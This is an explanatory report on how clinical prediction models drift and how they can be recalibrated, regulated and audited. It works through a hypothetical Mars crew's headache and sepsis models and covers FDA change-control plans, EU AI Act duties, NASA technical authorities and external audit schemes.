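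*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) introduces an alternative that works with machine learning models as well as regressions. The method balances simplicity against accuracy and accounts for uncertainty in small samples. In simulations, it generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, a new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common, and refitting when the links between inputs and outcomes had shifted. When the mix of patients had changed, it recommended a modest recalibration or no update.

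These choices gave calibration as good as or better than more complex updates. On real records from veterans' hospitals, however, Davis and colleagues found that small samples led the test to recommend simpler updates than later results justified. Updating too little is probably the better mistake for a crew to make, but it means that a recommendation of no change is weak evidence that a model is sound.

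### How far to trust 12 cases

The raw correction for the crew's headaches is 12/6 = 2.0, which would raise everyone's monthly risk from 10% to 20%. But the flight surgeons also know that the model worked on Earth. They can count this knowledge as if it came from earlier cases. If they give it the weight of 10 expected events, and assume that the model was exactly right about those, the corrected ratio is

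(10 + 12) / (10 + 6) = 1.4

Statisticians call the earlier knowledge a prior and the pull towards it shrinkage. The new risk is about 14%, and an engineer would enter the correction as an intercept of 0.36. The 95% range for the true ratio is now about 0.9 to 2.0, which includes 1, so the model may have been right before the correction.

Shrinkage makes the estimate less sensitive to chance but slower to reflect a large error. If the true O/E is between about 0.6 and 1.7, the shrunken estimate will typically be closer to it than the raw one. If the model predicts only half the true risk, a correction based on the shrunken estimate will usually be too small.

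The result depends on the weight of the prior:

| Weight of the prior, in expected events | Corrected O/E | Corrected monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw correction) | 2.0 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 25 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 11% |

Whoever sets the prior partly decides whether the crew takes preventive tablets. If the flight surgeons consider the tablets worthwhile at a risk of 13% or more, the crew takes them with a prior worth 10 events but not with a prior worth 25.

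Choosing a weight means assuming how wrong the model could be. A prior worth 10 events assumes a 95% chance that the true O/E lies between about 0.5 and 1.7. That range may be too narrow for a model's first use in space. The calibration of the COVID-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues describe varied so much between groups of patients on Earth that its record would justify a weight of only about 4.

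The centre of the prior is also a choice. Centring it on 1 assumes the model is right on average, but several of the hospital models described earlier came to predict too many events. If the flight surgeons expected this model to do the same and centred the prior on 0.8, the corrected ratio would be (8 + 12)/(10 + 6), or 1.25.

A developer has a reason to prefer a heavy prior centred on 1, because under that prior the product is presumed correct until there is strong evidence against it. Flight surgeons know the patients and the supplies, but they may have no experience expressing that knowledge as a number. They could work with a statistician independent of the developer to set a prior for each condition, and record the priors before launch. If they waited until the headaches had occurred, they could unintentionally choose the weight that led to the treatment they already preferred.

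### Updating after every outcome

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea continuously. Their method starts with a prior for the intercept and slope, predicts the next patient's outcome by averaging over the plausible values, and revises those values when the outcome arrives. A second version also allows for the right correction to change over time.

In simulations of 500 patients arriving one at a time, Feng and colleagues measured miscalibration with an index that is 0 for a perfect model. The index averaged 0.91 for the locked model, 0.35 for the continuously updated one, and 0.40 when the intercept and slope were refitted on all past cases without a prior. In the COPD records, where the diagnosis became less common over the years, the index was 1.53 for the locked model, 0.69 for the continuously updated one, and 0.45 for the updating version that allows for change. The two updating versions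 performed about equally well in most tests, and the researchers consider the simpler one sufficient in most settings.

The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much worse the updated predictions can be than the locked model's, on average, whatever happens to the data. The measure is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Leaving out constant factors, the limit is

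(d/T) × ln(1 + T/d)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of predictions. With two parameters and 100,000 admissions, it is about 0.0002, which is negligible. For a crew of four with one prediction each per month, T is 120 after 30 months and the limit is 0.07. A perfectly calibrated model that always predicts 10% has an average loss of 0.33, so the guarantee would allow the update to make matters about a fifth worse. With 15 adjustable parameters, it would allow the loss to rise by more than four-fifths.

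Engineers can tighten the guarantee by choosing a narrower prior. For recalibration, Feng and colleagues chose a prior that kept the limit within 5% of the locked model's initial loss. Flight surgeons may find it easier to agree on a tolerable loss than on a number of imaginary cases. But with so few predictions, a 5% limit would barely let the model change.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period. Feng and colleagues warn that their methods can do worse than the original model early on, when there are few cases. Their simulation used 500 patients. With one prediction per person each month, a crew of four would take more than ten years to produce that many cases, so a mission might never get past the early phase. The methods also need accurate outcome data, which a ship will often lack.

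The guarantee also doesn't protect each individual. In the simulations that gave the averages of 0.91 and 0.35, each patient belonged to either a small group or a large one. A single correction for everyone left the small group much worse calibrated than the large one, and separate corrections narrowed the gap. The same could happen within a crew. Suppose one astronaut had 10 of the 12 headaches. The model expected 1.5 from each person, so her own O/E is 6.7, while her three crewmates had 2 headaches between them instead of 4.5. Doubling everyone's predicted risk would still leave hers far too low, and would raise her crewmates' predictions when they were already too high.

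### Fixed dates

Engineers could recalibrate on fixed dates, such as once a quarter. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested this in the most detail, in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They fitted a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant to US patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated updates for 2010 to 2015, as the death rate fell from about 18% to 13%. Each quarter added about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table shows the calibration slope, which should be 1, when each update used only the data since the previous update.

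| Method | Every quarter | Every 2 quarters | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Refit all coefficients | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Refitting every quarter made the model's predictions nearly useless. Its calibration slope was 0.02, and patients with predicted risks of 5% and 50% had actual risks of about 13% and 14%. Some quarters included no patients with a large rise in creatinine, so their data could not show how much such a rise mattered. Even when refitted on two years of data, with about 480 deaths, the model had a worse slope than the one that was never refitted.

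The two simple corrections hardly changed the slope, but they brought the average predicted risk closer to the truth and improved the Brier score from 0.118 to about 0.113. They worked slightly better with more frequent updates. Closed testing did badly with quarterly data because 5 of its 12 updates were full refits. With at least two quarters of data, it performed much closer to the simple corrections while making fewer updates.

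These results make frequent updating look better than it would be in practice, because Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, when a hospital would have had to wait a year to learn which patients had survived. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test the strategies prospectively, with realistic delays.

Updating can also worsen calibration when nothing has changed. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, when the event rate was constant, every updating method resulted in worse calibration than no updating. When the rate rose or fell, the average error of the model without updates grew steadily, while the updated models followed the change.

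For a crew, a raw correction on fixed dates would give absurd results. In about two months out of three, nobody would have a headache, and a monthly correction would then cut everyone's predicted risk to zero. The shrinkage formula avoids this if it uses the total counts since launch. It also gives the same answer at month 15 whether engineers have applied it every month or only once, so the interval matters much less. The drawback is that old cases continue to count after conditions change.

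### Alarms

Engineers could instead recalibrate the model only when monitoring detects a problem. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) described updating models on predefined schedules as inefficient and sometimes detrimental, but it was announcing an alternative monitoring system built by its own researchers.

*Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy et al., 2020) evaluated a strategy that tests whether a model needs an update. The strategy mostly recommended occasional recalibration, and its predictions were better calibrated than those of models that were never updated or were refitted every year. In a comparison across the US veterans' health system, a kidney-injury model that was never updated had an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.75, where 1 means that as many cases occurred as the model predicted. Retraining it every year, five times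 in all, brought the ratio to 0.94. Updating it only when monitoring showed a need brought the ratio to 1.01, with one retraining and two recalibrations.

The COVID-19 system mentioned above also updated its model only when a check showed a problem. After every 500 patients it checked the most recent 2,000, and it updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 percentage points. This reduced the gap by about 10 points compared with never updating. But a crew of four, with one prediction per person each month, would take over ten years to reach 500 cases. An alarm based on illnesses could easily come too late, so on a ship this approach depends on faster signals, such as those from test objects and daily forecasts.

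### Mission events

Unlike hospitals, mission planners know the dates of some of the largest changes years ahead, so they could tie model updates to these events. The table suggests what each event might require.

| Event | What is likely to change | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in weightlessness | Normal readings and the rates of some illnesses | Switch to a correction prepared from earlier astronauts' records; start a second set of personal baselines |
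| Landing on Mars | Readings again, in about 38% of Earth's gravity, with no earlier crew to learn from | Give the prior less weight; measure new baselines; treat the model's risks with more caution |
| New instrument or batch of reagent | The readings, but not the patient | Measure the same samples with old and new, then convert the readings |
| New drug | The meaning of some readings in the person who takes it | Use a version of the model that includes the drug, or ignore the affected readings |

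Most of this doesn't rely on counting the crew's illnesses. If the old and new blood analysers each have a random error of 5%, the crew could measure eight samples on both in a day and find the average difference to within about 5%. A new drug is harder to correct for because it changes the link between readings and illness. Simulations by Davis and colleagues suggest that the model then needs refitting, which would have to use data from patients on Earth who take the drug.

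Feng and colleagues' second version could be adapted to such a calendar, though this extension is untested. It includes a probability that the right correction has changed since the last prediction, which they kept constant. Engineers could instead set this probability high at launch and landing and low in between, so that the software would adjust its correction quickly after a known change and very little otherwise.

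No recalibration schedule with set intervals appears to have been published for a crewed mission. MEDEA's designer comes closest by proposing periodic updates from Earth, but does not say how often. Urbina's planning document for NASA lists updating the decision support as a goal but sets no dates, and Scott and colleagues call in similarly general terms for software that adapts to new data. No trial of a recalibration schedule in an isolated station or a simulated mission appears to have been published. The demonstrations of NASA's assistant tested its advice and ultrasound guidance instead.

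The hospital results therefore support only a cautious plan. Engineers could prepare changes for known events before launch, review the evidence on fixed dates without having to change the model each time, and investigate sooner if an alarm sounds. In flight, they would normally adjust only the model's intercept, using a prior chosen in advance.

### From a warning to a tested update

After a warning, the crew should first freeze the model by stopping any learning, and save a copy of the model, its stored baselines and its recent inputs, so that nothing changes while people investigate. They could keep using its advice, marked as possibly unreliable, since switching the model off might leave them with nothing better.

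The next task is to find the cause. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, repeats an established rule that researchers should measure a model's performance in new data before updating it. On a ship, a measurement such as 12/6 is not enough, because it doesn't show the cause. The crew may have counted mild headaches that the flight surgeons would have left out, or treatment may have changed the outcomes. A fault in the air system may also have let carbon dioxide build up, which causes headaches. In that case the crew should repair the air system, because a model recalibrated on data from that period would overestimate everyone's risk once the air was clean.

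Mahmood and colleagues list worn or failing hardware among the reasons medical AI malfunctions. Suppose an expired reagent makes creatinine read 10% low, and engineers adjust the kidney model to compensate. When the crew opens a fresh batch, the model will be wrong because it will still be correcting for the old reagent. The crew should therefore check the instrument with a test solution and fix any fault first, then see whether any error remains.

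If the model still needs a change, engineers can run the new version alongside the old one, giving both the same readings but showing the crew only the old version's advice. Mahmood and colleagues recommend a similar trial for newly installed hospital tools. Staff would compare the tool's results with what later happens to patients, and the tool would not influence decisions until they had done this for enough patients.

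A crew has too few people for a silent trial to show, during a mission, which version of a model predicts better. Suppose the new headache model, with its 14% risk, is right and the old one is wrong. The trial would need about 420 person-months on average, or nearly nine years with four people, before the outcomes favoured the new version by odds of 20 to 1. A silent trial of a few weeks can still reveal crashes, absurd answers and readings that the new version mishandles. It can also show how often the two versions would lead to different treatment, and doctors can examine those cases one by one.

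Most of the evidence about accuracy would have to come from the reference case set and patients' records from Earth. Engineers can run both versions of the model on these and score emergencies separately. They should decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy they will accept for each dangerous condition. If only the intercept changes, they can also recalculate all the crew's past risks in seconds, but they cannot use the headache cases behind the correction as an independent test of it.

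If the new version passes and the change is authorised, the crew can switch during a quiet period, keeping the old version on board. Returning to the old version must restore everything the update changed, including thresholds, instructions, documents and personal baselines, because nobody has tested the old model with the new baselines. The flight surgeons should also decide in advance what would make them go back, because a crew with a sick patient would have little time to debate it.

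### Two numbers or two gigabytes

A new intercept and slope occupy about 8 bytes. Sending them in a 1,000-byte message would take about 3 milliseconds at 3.1 megabits per second, the rate The Space Review gives for Mars. Nearly all the delay would come from the signal's travel time of up to 22 minutes. Sending a 2-gigabyte model at the same rate would take about 1.4 hours, plus the travel time.

That rate is uncertain, and the link to the ship may be slower than the link to Earth, because spacecraft usually send far more data than they receive. At a tenth of that rate, sending the model would take 14 hours, while sending the two numbers would still take a fraction of a second.

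A 14-hour transfer would be tolerable for a planned update, but less so if the ship were about to lose contact behind the Sun. Engineers would also have to check that every part had arrived intact, and the crew would need to repeat the tests on the ship's computer. A crew member could check the correction's two numbers, a and b, by reading them aloud, and could undo the correction by setting a to 0 and b to 1.

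Recalibration also needs less data from the crew than refitting does. Schnellinger and colleagues point out that recalibration requires only predicted risks and outcomes, whereas refitting requires all the patients' individual readings. The crew could send Earth 60 predictions, each with a yes or no for whether the predicted event happened, and keep the rest of their medical records on the ship. They could even calculate the correction themselves during a communications blackout, using the prior that the flight surgeons set before launch.

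## Who may approve a change to a medical model after release?

A crew that can calculate a correction to its medical model also needs to know whether it is allowed to apply that correction. On Earth, manufacturers need a regulator's permission for significant changes, but they can get it in advance for changes they have planned. On a ship bound for Mars, several NASA officials could have a role in the decision, but it is unclear which of them would approve a new version in flight, or whether medical device law would apply.

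### Permission in advance in the United States

A US manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its model every few months could therefore have to submit many applications. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

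The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a three-part plan. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the guidance includes a decision flowchart and six scenarios. The December 2024 edition also includes these and explains each part of the plan in detail. The guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is.

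The manufacturer lists each change and the reason for it in the description of modifications. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to make each change, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether every device will change in the same way. A correction fitted to one crew would be a "local adaptation", and the manufacturer would have to describe the local conditions that justify it.

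In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result, install it and tell users what has changed. It sets the pass mark beforehand and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with the previous version and the original device. Comparing it with the original guards against bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates. If a version fails because of a problem with the planned change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

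The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For example, if a model underestimates everyone's risk, either raising its predictions or lowering the treatment threshold would be reasonable, but doing both would correct the same error twice.

To illustrate the limits of a plan, the FDA describes hypothetical devices, including software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. A version that passes can go into use without a new application. But if the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must apply again before adding that claim.

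A manufacturer that retrains ventilator software for a group of patients named in its plan still needs a new application if it has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. A ship's crew would have the same problem if it ran out of the test kit named in the protocol and confirmed infections some other way.

A planned change must also keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that wanted to use data from patients outside the intended population would have to apply again, so a plan for hospital patients would not cover astronauts unless the original application had included them. Departing from a plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can then seek to have it seized.

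The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself, which it calls continuous learning, but it decides on each device separately. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. In all six scenarios, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, they do not show whether any authorised device already learns continuously in use.

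### Learning systems under EU law

The Medical Device Regulation, one of the European Union's two sets of rules for medical AI, requires manufacturers to manage a device's risks for as long as it is in use. Onitiu and colleagues discuss a hypothetical lung cancer detector that learns from new patients. If it began to detect cancer in groups it was not designed for, its manufacturer would have to reassess the risks and check that the device still suited its intended use.

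The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for systems that keep learning after sale. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) write in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* that medical AI is likely to count as high-risk under the Act. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to prevent feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or to reduce the risk as far as possible. Retraining a model on its own unconfirmed diagnoses would be an example of such a loop.

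Article 43 of the Act resembles the American plan. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and a substantial modification requires a new one. But if the system continues to learn, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial. Providers therefore have the same incentive as in the United States to identify likely changes early.

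Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. These data could reveal interference between models, such as that between the kidney and mortality models in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk systems.

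### When drift becomes a significant change

A manufacturer with an approved plan still has to decide when a model has drifted far enough to need changing. The review by Rotalinti and colleagues reports the consensus on this question of a working group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact, and setting a warning level and an action level in advance. It gives no universal number for either level, because errors that are acceptable in a screening tool can be dangerous in emergency diagnosis.

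The reviewers roughly define gradual drift as drift over 5 to 10 years and abrupt drift as drift over days or weeks. By that measure, a Mars mission would end before most gradual drift was complete. In breast screening, abrupt drift occurred when an update to the mammography machine's software tripled the number of women an AI system recalled for further tests, even though the AI model itself had not changed.

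Drift can be measured by the fall in AUC, the calibration error or the number of patients whose care would change. Counting patients makes particular sense for a crew. In the earlier antibiotic example, the error mattered because the 8% treatment threshold lay between the predicted risk of 10% and the real risk of 6%. If the model had predicted 3% and the real risk had been 1.8%, the proportional error would have been the same, but the crew would have withheld the drug at either risk.

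Rotalinti and colleagues also treat a change in a model's decision threshold as a form of concept drift, and warn that it can greatly affect safety. A regulator might therefore not consider a threshold change a minor update.

The manufacturer is mainly responsible for monitoring. Regulators enforce this through audits and reporting duties instead of watching each model themselves. The reviewers expect closer monitoring when a model was trained on little data or works in rapidly changing conditions, and both would be true of a model for a Mars crew. Their review is expert opinion and creates no new legal duties. An MHRA guide, last reviewed in September 2024, already describes monitoring as legally required in Great Britain and gives drift as a reason.

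### Who decides on a spacecraft

The physician astronaut who directs care on a Mars mission could presumably ignore a model's advice about one patient. But replacing the model would affect every later patient, possibly including the physician herself. Urbina leaves the crew's level of autonomy to future analysis.

NASA divides authority over its missions between programme managers and three technical authorities, which cover engineering, safety, and health and medicine. The Chief Health and Medical Officer heads the health and medical authority. The technical authorities can object to a decision without answering to the managers responsible for its cost and schedule. Under NPR 7120.5, NASA's rules for managing spaceflight programmes, a manager who wants to accept a risk to human safety needs the agreement of the responsible technical authority and the consent of the people who would bear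 the risk, or their representatives.

The health and medical authority would be the natural choice to judge whether a model gives good advice. But the model would also run on the ship's computers and might share data with other systems, which would concern the engineering and safety authorities. It is still unclear how these authorities would divide the approval of a medical model that changes in flight.

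Several NASA standards are relevant. NASA-STD-3001 sets health requirements for crews, and Urbina lists it among the documents that apply to the medical system. NASA-STD-7009 covers the credibility of models and simulations, including how well developers have validated them and how uncertain the results are. NPR 7150.2 sets requirements for software engineering, and NASA-STD-8739.8 covers software assurance, which checks that software is safe and meets its requirements. The requirements are stricter for software that could endanger a crew than for a research tool, so those for a medical model would depend largely on how NASA classified it.

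These standards fit a locked model best, because engineers can test each version before release. A model that updated itself daily would produce about 900 versions during a mission. Even a single new intercept is hard to classify. It might need formal testing and approval if NASA treated it as new software, but a flight surgeon could send it in a message if NASA treated it as medical advice.

It is also unclear which space missions US device law would cover. The legal definition of a device covers software intended to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions, and does not exclude use in space. The ban on unauthorised devices depends on interstate commerce, which the law defines to include commerce between a state and "any place outside thereof". A company that sold a diagnostic model for a private flight would probably need the FDA's permission. NASA could argue that building software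 for its own crew isn't commerce, but it could still choose to buy an authorised device or follow the FDA's guidance.

Private crews would have little other protection. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches, but a 2024 law bars it from most regulation of the safety of people on board until January 2028. Operators must tell passengers about the risks and obtain their written consent.

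### An illustrative change plan

Whoever has the authority could settle many of these questions before launch. Sullivan (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on clinical trials, that researchers should specify in advance which changes to a system require new validation or independent review, and who can override or suspend it. The plan below applies this idea to the headache model from the previous section, which estimates each crew member's monthly risk at 10%. The plan is an illustration that neither NASA nor a regulator has approved.

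| Who decides | Change | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | Stop using the model, or return to the launch version | At any time; inform Earth afterwards |
| Crew alone | Correct the intercept with the formula and prior chosen before launch | Stay within 0.4 of the launch value; instruments and reference cases must pass their checks |
| Crew alone | Convert readings from a replacement blood-pressure cuff | The two cuffs differ by no more than 5 mmHg on average when used on the same people |
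| Earth must approve | Change the intercept by more than 0.4, or change the slope, prior or treatment threshold | A flight surgeon and an independent statistician must agree |
| Earth must approve | Install new coefficients, inputs or software | Engineers test the new version against the launch version, and the crew repeats the tests on board |
| Forbidden | Train the model on its own unconfirmed diagnoses | It could reinforce its own errors |
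| Forbidden | Use the model for a condition nobody has tested it on | No evidence would support its estimates |
| Forbidden | Change a pass mark after seeing the results, or delete the launch version or the record of changes | Nobody could reliably check or undo the update |

The table would serve as the description of modifications. Under the modification protocol, the crew medical officer would count the headaches every three months, using a definition agreed before launch. She would check the instruments and calculate the new intercept, and a crewmate would repeat the calculation. The software would then run the launch, current and proposed versions of the model on the reference case set. If a check failed, the crew would record the failure and keep the current version.

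The crew could apply the correction of 0.36 calculated earlier from 12 headaches in 15 months. A thirteenth headache would raise the correction to 0.41, which is over the limit, so Earth would have to decide. The limit applies to the total change from the launch version, so the crew could not get around it with several small changes. If the ship were out of contact behind the Sun, the crew would have to wait, perhaps for three weeks. That wait is acceptable for a headache model, but planners might choose a different rule for a model used in emergencies.

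For the impact assessment, engineers could calculate the largest effect a mistaken correction could have. An intercept change of 0.4 can move a 10% risk to about 7% or 14%, but it cannot change any risk by more than 10 percentage points. If the crew takes preventive tablets at a risk of 13% or more, this correction can change the decision only for people whose original risk estimate was between about 9% and 18%.

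Planners could set a different limit on model changes for each condition. A fairly wide limit is reasonable for headaches, because an unnecessary tablet does little harm. The limit for sepsis could be zero, because a mistaken correction could use up the last antibiotic or withhold it from someone who needed it, and the crew would see too few cases to justify any change.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

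A change plan written before launch can list only the changes that somebody thought of. Doctors first described SANS in detail in 2011, fifty years after the first human spaceflight, so a plan written in 2000 for an eye model would probably not have mentioned swollen optic discs. A crew in its second year away from Earth could encounter something equally unexpected, and the FDA's preference for specific changes would then be a handicap.

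Planners can reply that they don't need to know the cause if they limit the size of the change. The crew could apply the headache correction whether the extra headaches came from weightlessness or from something no doctor had seen before. The FDA's suggested guardrails for automatic updates work similarly, although a manufacturer would still have to test each change against a pass mark.

I think this reply is only partly successful, because a limit on the change does not limit the model's error.

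If the real monthly risk had tripled to 30%, the crew could raise the estimate only to about 14% without help. The plan would stop them from making most of the correction they needed, though it would also protect them from a bad one.

Reaching the limit would be a reason to call Earth, but it would not be a dependable alarm. If the true risk had been 20% since launch, only about 42% of missions would have 13 or more headaches by month 15. A model that was right all along would still reach the upper or lower limit on about 2% of missions.

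An intercept correction cannot help when the meaning of one reading has changed. The crew would then need new coefficients from Earth, where there might be no data on the problem either.

The crew's most useful power may therefore be to stop using the model, since they can do so without knowing what is wrong or waiting for permission. But they would need a replacement. A printed chart of symptoms and doses might be enough for headaches. For sepsis, the planners would have to prepare a backup procedure that a crew member without medical training could follow.

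## How could outsiders audit a medical AI during a mission?

A crew can stop using a medical model at any time, but they need advice they can trust about when to stop. The developer and the agency running the mission both have a stake in that advice, because if the model failed, the developer would lose business and the agency would have to explain why it had relied on the model. In an external audit, people who work for neither assess whether the crew should keep using it.

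Ordinary monitoring can go wrong without any dishonesty. Suppose the headache model predicted 6 cases and the crew recorded 12. An engineer who helped to build the model decides that 5 of them were too mild to count, so the O/E ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.2 and nobody investigates. An independent auditor would apply the definition of a headache agreed before launch. She would need the crew's original records, because the engineer's summary would list only 7 headaches. If she concluded that the model was wrong, she would also need the power to have it suspended, because otherwise the agency could keep using it despite her report.

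### Audit schemes on Earth

Hospitals have several ways of checking medical AI, but few combine independence, access to the evidence and the power to stop a model. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for auditing one. The auditor defines what the model is for, lists the ways it could fail and ranks them, for example by severity and likelihood. She collects the documentation and earlier test results. Then she looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, measures its performance in subgroups of patients and tests it on difficult inputs. Finally, she recommends changes and plans the next audit.

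An outside auditor can run new cases through the model and see only its answers. According to Liu and colleagues, this "black box" audit gives most of the benefit of an audit with access to the model's code, which developers rarely share, for commercial reasons. If the model does badly, the developer can retrain it or change its threshold, and the hospital can add human checks, restrict its use or withdraw it. A hospital can also agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which staff remove the model immediately.

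Liu and colleagues adapted this procedure from a method for internal audits, and they want developers and users to carry it out together, so it is not strictly external. They leave open who should be responsible for it.

Kolla and colleagues, who measured the drift in the veterans' model, urge regular performance audits for "postmarket recertification", comparing them to the surveillance of drugs after approval. A model that had to be recertified could presumably lose its certificate, so the audit could have consequences. But they don't say who should do the audits or how often. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a scoping review, reports a similar gap more generally, with no formal requirement for how often internal or external audits should take place and no harmonised guidance on who should be on the audit team.

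Auditing is harder when no doctor sees the model's work. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss software that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law does not yet allow. They propose that radiologists could check a random sample of the cleared X-rays. They give no sample size, but if radiologists checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the software was wrong about fewer than 1% of the X-rays it cleared.

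The American College of Radiology already runs a registry called Assess-AI. Participating hospitals send it their AI results, details of each scan, patient demographics and the radiologist's report. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the registry measures how often the AI and the radiologist agree, and compares that rate with those at similar hospitals and nationally. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and the College acknowledges that such models make mistakes. If the language model misread 2% of reports, even a perfect imaging AI would appear to be wrong about 2% of the time.

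The American College of Radiology provides an outside comparison, but each hospital investigates the disagreements itself and decides what to do about them. In a practice guide approved with a partner society, the College (2026) tells hospitals to keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, monitor for drift and define their own stop rules.

Certification schemes are further removed from the models. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible AI use in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the certificate covers an organisation's governance, not individual AI products. A hospital could therefore hold it and still use a badly calibrated model. URAC, another accreditor, planned to launch a scheme in the third quarter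 of 2025 (Healthcare Innovation, *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification*, 2025).

The table compares the schemes that look at a model's performance.

| Scheme | Who checks | What they see | How often | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical algorithmic audit | Developers and users, preferably together | Test results, documentation and, if possible, the model | Repeatedly, with no set interval | Retraining, restricted use or withdrawal |
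| Recertification | Unspecified | Accuracy, calibration, and changes in patients and workflows | "Regular" | Recalibration or retraining; loss of the certificate not discussed |
| Re-reading cleared X-rays | Radiologists | A random selection of X-rays | Ongoing, with no set sample size | Updates to the model; no stop rule given |
| Assess-AI | The College compares results; hospitals investigate | AI results, scan details, demographics and report text | Continuously | The hospital decides |

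### What audits have found

An audit can find a serious fault that is not apparent from a model's overall error rate. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its overall error rate was 2.5%, but the auditor noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease, kept appearing among the mistakes. She labelled all such cases in the data and found that the model's error rate on them was 50%. If one patient in 100 were such a case, these errors would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate.

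The proposed remedy was further monitoring and, if the fault was confirmed, excluding these patients from the model's intended use. Liu and colleagues do not report that anyone made the change. The auditor had also helped write the framework, and the audit appeared as a supplement to her and her colleagues' study of the model. The audit is therefore good evidence that the method can find faults, but not that an outsider would get the same access.

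They also cite a test of a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. It did worst on untreated patients, who would benefit most from a diagnosis. A crew would need the model to work on untreated patients, because they would consult it before treating anyone.

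Audit results can influence whether a model is used. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, which covers models used to plan care near the end of life, 90% of the decision makers said that information such as performance and calibration affected whether they would switch a model on. This figure is self-reported and does not measure whether care improved. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model were independent of the company, and Epic later released a second version, but the timing alone does not prove that their findings prompted it.

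### Calls for audit in space medicine

Specific calls for an external audit are hard to find in space medicine. The closest may be in *Concerns of Mental Health Amongst the Stars*, an essay on AI therapy for astronauts by the bioethicist Bowers. She recommends that people on the ground monitor how well the system works whenever communication allows, with the astronauts' continuous consent. She does not specify how often they should do this or what should happen if the system performs badly. She also does not specify who they should be, so they could all be agency employees rather than outsiders.

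MEDEA aims to make every medical decision traceable, which would help an auditor, but its design does not specify an outside reviewer. *Future Astronaut-Agent Medical Collaboration Opportunities for Long-Duration Human Spaceflight* (Wojdecka, Balint and Platt, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 experts to study trust between astronauts and medical software. Wojdecka, Balint and Platt argue that a crew should trust a system only if it is trustworthy, and their recommendations concern interface design.

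The arrangement described below combines hospital practice with standard methods from computer security. It is an illustration rather than a tested design.

### What the ship would record

Auditors need a record of the AI's advice to examine it. The table shows a log entry for the feverish crew member whose sepsis risk the model estimated at 10%.

| What the ship records | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
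|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Temperature 38.9°C, pulse 112, blood results, analyser and reagent batch | To rerun the case and check for an instrument fault |
| Version | Model, instructions, documents, thresholds and stored baselines | To use the same system on Earth |
| Output | Sepsis risk 10%; antibiotic advised | To compare with the rerun |
| Crew's decision | Gave the antibiotic 40 minutes later | To see whether the crew followed the advice |
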